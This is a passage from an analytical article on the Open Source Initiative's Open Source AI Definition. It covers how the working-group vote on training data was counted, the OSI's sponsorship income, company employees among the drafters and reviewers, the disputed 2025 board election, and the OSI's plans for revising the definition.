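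The drop-off the OSI pointed to remains after the correction. Under the OSI's own grouping, data preprocessing code has 35 votes and training data has 28, and no gap further down the list is as wide. If there had to be a line, this was a defensible place for it. In the BLOOM group, however, the two components tied with 11 votes each.

The scale has a worse problem, which neither side made much of. It adds up votes for four different freedoms, although the definition requires all four. If people can't study a system without its training data, then the data is necessary, even if they can run and share the system without it. Suppose all 32 members had agreed on that and had voted for the data under "study" and nowhere else. The data would have received 32 votes, which is 1.62μ, or "likely required", on Johnston's list and 1.32μ, or "maybe", on the OSI's grouping. The data could therefore have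 been left out of the draft even though every member thought it was indispensable for one of the four freedoms.

The vote was much closer on "study" alone. Fifteen of the 32 members on the OSI's list (47%) voted that people need the data to study a system. A participant in *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, the thread on draft 0.0.6, had already broken this vote down by group. Five of nine members in the BLOOM group, four of five in the Pythia group and four of nine in the OpenCV group had voted yes, but only two in the Llama 2 group had. (The group sizes differ slightly from those in the OSI's final list.) These figures support Zacchiroli's view that the groups were evenly split, and they don't depend on μ, the grouping of rows or the -1 votes.

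An even split still doesn't determine what the definition should require. One participant in *We heard you*, who was trained in statistics, found it odd to ask for votes on something he thought should follow logically from the four freedoms. He would rather have read the reasoning of the people who thought they could study a model without its data. The OSI published each group's totals and some unresolved questions, but the totals don't show why people voted as they did.

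### What the OSI used the vote for

Maffulli replied that critics had mistaken the purpose of the co-design process. In *We heard you*, he wrote that it "was not supposed to be democratic" and aimed to represent a wide range of interests. He agreed with Zacchiroli that the vote showed no consensus, however the votes were counted. According to Maffulli, the split on training data only gave the OSI a working hypothesis for the system reviews, that a definition could admit the right systems without requiring the dataset. He said the reviews had confirmed it, but acknowledged that the test was small.

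Maffulli didn't invent the account he gave in September after the fact, since it more or less matches an earlier reply in *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*. When the participant in the draft 0.0.6 thread pointed to the majorities in the BLOOM and Pythia groups, the reply was that everyone knew the debate on data was divisive. It proposed moving to the next phase, seeing what happened with the draft as it stood, and recording any objections. It also warned that the board would have little interest in a definition that no meaningful system could meet. If the vote was only meant to supply a hypothesis to test, a counting error matters less, because the OSI could have tested the same hypothesis after a tie.

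But the OSI's announcements described the vote differently. The *Open Source AI Definition* weekly update of 4 March 2024 presented the results as recommendations that the working groups "have produced" and called them a major milestone. A month later, in *Report of working group document review*, "the groups' recommendations" had become the checklist in draft 0.0.6. The groups had voted on components, and the organisers had turned the votes into recommendations using a scale and a cut-off of their own, so the groups had not recommended leaving out the data in any ordinary sense. Someone who read only these posts would reasonably have thought that a panel of experts had considered whether the data was necessary and decided that it wasn't. The OSI later wrote in its final report that a few people had "misunderstood" the voting as a tool of democratic representation, but its own wording had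 encouraged that misunderstanding.

The OSI also cited the exercise to defend requiring "data information" instead of the data itself. In its post on draft 0.0.8, it wrote that "data information" had come out of the co-design process, in which reviewers had ranked training datasets below both training code and data transparency. The datasets did rank below training code, but if the OSI meant this vote, it was wrong about transparency. The closest items on the ballot were the data card, a short standard description of a dataset, and "all other data documentation". On Johnston's totals they received 7 and 17 votes, against 28 for the data itself. The OSI's original results had them in the same order, with the data as a "maybe", the documentation as "likely not required" and the data card as "not required".

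By the vote's logic, a draft that left out the data should also have left out the description of it. The OSI added the description anyway. In the discussion under *Report of working group document review*, it explained that AI systems depend on data in a way that software does not, so developers have to account for the data even if they don't release it. That's a sensible reason to require the description, but it didn't come from the vote.

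## Whether the OSI answers to its sponsors or its members

The working-group vote didn't settle the data rule, so the OSI's staff and board had to decide it. Sponsors provide about half of the OSI's income and members provide very little, but neither group can dismiss the board. Members and affiliated organisations vote on who should join the board, which then decides whether to accept the result.

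### Where the money comes from

In *A year of tremendous progress*, its review of 2024, the OSI reported this income, in thousands of dollars:

| Source | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorships | 353 | 520 |
| Contributions | 139 | 227 |
| Grants | 0 | 249 |
| Events | 244 | 33 |
| Membership dues | 23 | 26 |

The OSI's total revenue in 2024 was $1.09 million, according to ProPublica's *Open Source Initiative*, which draws on tax filings. Sponsorships made up about 48% of that and dues 2.4%. The corporate share could be higher or lower than 48%, because some sponsors may not be companies, and companies may also have made contributions or paid for events.

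The OSI's combined revenue from sponsorships and events fell from $597,000 to $553,000 in the year the definition came out. Sponsorships alone rose by 47%, while event revenue fell. The rise may not have been a reward for the definition, since the OSI may have recorded some of its 2023 event sponsors under event revenue.

The blogger Stephen Downes wrote that major sponsors of the OSI's 2023 event on defining open source AI included Google, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Amazon and the investment firm OSS Capital. He added that they were "not exactly who I'd trust to define 'open'". A critic in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* also counted Intel and Meta among the most generous sponsors.

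The OSI sold sponsorships for the definition work. In the *OSI Annual Report 2023* (2024), Stefano Maffulli wrote that the main task for 2024 was to get consensus on a definition, and that the OSI could expand its small team only with readers' financial support. The packages listed in *OSI Sponsor 2024* (2024) cost from $3,000 to $50,000. The top package included the largest logo, 48 mentions on social media, a talk at each meeting and an invitation to join a panel at All Things Open, where the OSI launched version 1.0. No package offered a vote or a right to approve drafts, but one sponsor at the top rate would have paid nearly twice as much as all the members' dues for the year.

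Some of the money came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy with no AI products to sell. The OSI approached the foundation for help in reaching people who couldn't travel to the early workshops, and it credits the grant with funding the outreach that brought in volunteers such as Rahmat Akintola. The OSI didn't give the size of the grant in its final report, but its income from all grants in 2024 was $249,000.

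The OSI gets half its income from sponsors, so it has a reason not to upset them. That is a fair ground for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the OSI changed anything for their sake. Critics have produced no evidence that a sponsor threatened to leave or that a draft changed after a sponsor asked for it. The OSI did acknowledge "some churn" among its sponsors as it entered 2025, but didn't say who had left or why.

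### Company employees in the drafting

The OSI's final report gives the affiliations of the working-group members and of the volunteers who later reviewed AI systems. The table counts people whose listed employer is a company.

| Group | People | Company employees | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8 | 3 | Meta (2), Intel |
| BLOOM | 8 | 2 | Google, LINAGORA |
| Pythia | 6 | 2 | Microsoft, Samsung |
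| OpenCV | 10 | 1 | Oasis Software Technology |
| All working groups | 32 | 8 | |
| System reviewers | 21 | 8 | Google (2), Meta (2), LINAGORA, Nutanix, Oasis, Samsung |

Company employees therefore made up a quarter of the working group members and 38% of the reviewers, with six people appearing in both counts. Adding the consultants, a researcher who also worked for a health company and the reviewer from the LLM360 project would bring the totals to 10 of 32 members and 12 of 21 reviewers. Company employees had no majority in any working group, though a minority can decide a close vote. Their share was largest in the Llama 2 group, the only one whose members could cast -1 votes.

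It's harder to find favouritism in the reviews. The two Meta employees among the reviewers helped review Llama 2, which failed. The two Google employees reviewed OLMo, another developer's model, while someone with no listed tie to Google reviewed Google's T5. The least independent reviews were of models from smaller developers. LLM360 certified its own model, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, its developer.

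Some companies complained to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) that they had too little influence. They said they never had a chance to officially endorse the text or ask for changes. Their employees had volunteered, but the drafting moved too fast for senior management to approve their comments, and the OSI accepted feedback only in public. Other companies found the process too open-ended and stopped taking part.

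This complaint counts against the idea that companies dictated the text through official channels, but it can't rule out private conversations. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful* suspects there were some, and argues that outsiders can't tell whether arguments are being kept secret or don't exist.

The endorsements at launch fit the companies' account. Bloomberg, SUSE, Mercado Libre, Nextcloud and LINAGORA endorsed the definition, but Google, GitHub, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Intel and Meta did not.

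### What the companies got

T5 was the only model from a large technology company to pass the reviews. Google released it in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. The volunteers did not review Gemma, Google's newer family of open-weight models. The models that companies were promoting at the time of the reviews, such as Llama 2 and Grok, failed.

Meta rejected the definition on the day it appeared. A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (*OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source*, 2024) that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that earlier definitions did not cover the complexity of current models. SiliconANGLE noted that Llama's licence restricted services with more than 700 million users, and that Meta had published neither its training data nor a full description of it.

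These failures count against capture at launch, but the critics also worry that a company could later adopt an open licence, release its training code and describe its data, then call the model open source while keeping the data to itself. The OSI's own results show that part of this route is feasible, since it found that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass if their developers changed only the licence.

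Many developers have since adopted OSI-approved licences. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the OSI reported that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla study had one, but warned that this did not mean the models met the Open Source AI Definition.

The data description may be harder to supply than the licence. SiliconANGLE suggested that Meta was keeping quiet about its data because publishers and authors were suing it over copyright. A company in that position would gain little from the OSI's data rule, which lets it withhold the text of a book but makes it say where it got the book. The rule therefore suits companies that are willing to name their sources but not to publish the material.

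The result alone can't show whether the OSI had its sponsors' interests in mind, because its legal and medical arguments would have led it to the same rule.

### The 2025 board election

Five months after the launch, critics of the definition tried to get onto the OSI's board, which has twelve seats. According to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, individual members elect four directors, affiliates elect four, and the board appoints the rest. The affiliates were about 76 organisations, such as Debian. Individuals can join for free, but only those who pay can vote.

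Kuhn (2025) pointed out in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* that the elections are also only advisory. The board can decline to seat the winners.

On 22 January the OSI announced that one affiliate seat and two individual seats were open, with nominations until 17 February. Bradley Kuhn stood for the affiliate seat. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and a former OSI director, stood for an individual one. Their joint platform called on the OSI to repeal the definition and to revise the agreement that directors sign, FOSS Force reported in *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025). (Fontana's candidacy is also a reminder that an employer is a poor guide to someone's views, since Red Hat belongs to IBM.)

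Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, wanted to run against the definition too. Debian considered nominating Faraone for an affiliate seat but didn't, because Kuhn was already running for what everyone thought was the only one. Faraone then applied for an individual seat on the last evening, California time. The OSI refused the nomination, saying it was about three hours late.

The OSI had set the deadline in Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California in February, but its website gave only the date. The OSI said that accepting Faraone would be unfair to the other candidates, according to *OSI's Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results* in FOSS Force. The article also reported that the OSI had extended voting hours a couple of years earlier after a similar mix-up.

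Then it emerged that the OSI had the seats the wrong way round. Two affiliate seats and one individual seat were open. The OSI corrected this after nominations had closed but before it sent out ballots on 7 March. (FOSS Force's later article on the petition puts the correction after the vote, but Kuhn was already writing about it on 3 March.)

The two mistakes made each other worse. Kuhn wrote that if Debian had known about the second affiliate seat, it would have nominated Faraone a week before the deadline, and the time zone would not have mattered. The error helped Kuhn by leaving him a small field for two seats, but he still asked the OSI to reopen nominations. Another candidate, though willing to continue, wrote in the forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025* (2025) that Kuhn had a valid point. The OSI went ahead without reopening nominations.

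Kuhn had also emailed contacts at 55 of the affiliates to offer to answer questions. Within hours of sending the ballots, the OSI's election team told affiliates that at least one candidate had been contacting them without consent, and called such messages spam. Kuhn said nobody had told candidates they couldn't do this. Whatever the staff intended, they should not have criticised a candidate's campaign while people were voting.

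The most serious dispute began about an hour after voting closed, when the OSI emailed the 11 candidates who were not already directors and gave them 47 hours to sign the board agreement or face disqualification. The agreement requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". Kuhn and Fontana objected to that clause because it would have stopped them from criticising the definition in public as directors.

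Kuhn wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) that Fontana had asked about this at the candidates' orientation, and that the OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, had confirmed that candidates need not sign unless they won. Kuhn and Fontana returned signed copies with the clause struck out. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed the agreement but missed the deadline. The OSI removed all three before counting the votes.

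The OSI's leaders explained their reasons to Open Source Watch. Hinds said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that no candidates had previously announced that they would not sign it. Maffulli said the OSI had heard during the voting that some candidates did not intend to sign. He told Kuhn that the document Kuhn had returned was not the one every other candidate and director had signed.

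In *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), the OSI published these results:

| Voters | Seats | Candidates counted | Ballots | Valid ballots | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 2 | 4 | 48 | 47 | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle |
| Individual members | 1 | 5 | 159 | 148 | McCoy Smith |

Piana was an incumbent and had helped write the AI definition. The figures don't show how the excluded candidates would have done, because voters rank the candidates, and when the OSI removed a name from a ballot, the voter's next choice moved up. Some of the 11 empty individual ballots may have ranked only removed candidates, but the OSI did not say.

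The OSI was entitled to require the same agreement from every director, but it didn't have to discard the votes to do so. Because the election was advisory, the board could have counted every ballot, published the totals and then refused to seat any winner who would not sign. That would have been awkward if Kuhn or Fontana had won, but members would have known the result.

Even on the board, the two men would have held only two of its twelve seats, so they could not have repealed the definition by themselves. They could have argued against it publicly as directors, which the agreement forbids.

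FOSS Force accused the OSI of unfairly disadvantaging the reformers. Kuhn, writing before the exclusions, did not think the election was rigged and blamed innocent error. The seat mix-up fits his explanation, since it helped the OSI's leading critic. But the demand for signatures was, by Maffulli's own account, a deliberate response to candidates who might refuse. Kuhn later accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots. None of these accounts includes evidence that a sponsor asked for the exclusions.

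Two free software advocates, Ian Kelling and Aaron Wolf, started a petition for the full count. The OSI published a retrospective on 21 April that did not include the count. In the retrospective, the OSI admitted "limitations and corner cases" in its procedures and promised to check candidates' eligibility before voting and have them sign a candidate agreement when nominated. The board also acknowledged that supporters wanted a better way to give feedback on its decisions, including the AI definition, but it called elections "a poor vehicle" for this and said it would provide other channels.

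Binding elections might not make the OSI more independent of companies. Kuhn himself sees some merit in a board that chooses its own members, because a company could otherwise buy memberships for its employees and take over. The individual vote had 148 valid ballots, so about 150 employees could have outvoted everyone else.

### Plans for the next version

Maffulli left in October 2025 to work on open source AI and data governance, and Deborah Bryant became interim executive director. Bryant (2025), in *A Season of Change at OSI*, thanked GitHub, Cisco and the payments company Block for new or renewed sponsorships. In *Must-See Recordings Now Available*, the OSI advertised for a permanent successor who would increase and diversify its funding, and it later hired Duane O'Brien. O'Brien (2026), in *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report*, announced a fellowship that would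 drive the OSI's AI work and said that Gabriel Toscano had been hired as the first fellow.

The new leadership has kept the distinction between open weights and open source. In August 2026, the OSI wrote in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify a system. It has still defended both kinds of model against possible US restrictions, as O'Brien (2026) explained that month in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*. In September it backed calls for more open American models, and Steen-James (2026) described the benefits of open source AI and open-weight models over closed ones in *We Must Open the Frontier*. In US policy debates, the OSI thus supports companies that publish only weights, though they still can't use its label.

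Mozilla, whose foundation endorsed version 1.0, has promoted a different approach in *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026). The work began with a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. The framework treats openness as a gradient with no single correct level, and describes data, code, weights and documentation separately. The OSI had rejected the idea of a gradient in *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), where Maffulli insisted on a single threshold. The two approaches can coexist, since a regulator could use Mozilla's categories to describe a model and the OSI's threshold to decide whether it qualifies for an exemption.

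The OSI scheduled its first discussions of the definition's future for Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and Barcelona on 27 October. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes them as small gatherings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. In the Raleigh invitation, *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), the OSI asked recipients not to share the registration link, to keep the discussion among "a small group of experts". In 2024, the OSI put its votes and reviews in public spreadsheets. Private talks may suit the companies that could not comment publicly then, but will make it harder for others to check what those companies ask for.

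The OSI has not announced any proposal to require training data. A year after the launch, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) advertised a talk on recommendations to the board for an updated definition, without saying what they were. The OSI's invitations to the salons mention the definition's impact and practical application but not a data requirement, which participants may still raise. In its 2025 conference report, though, the OSI defended data information at length and asked to hear more from developers in biotechnology, computer vision and medicine, the field where it has its best argument for keeping the rule.
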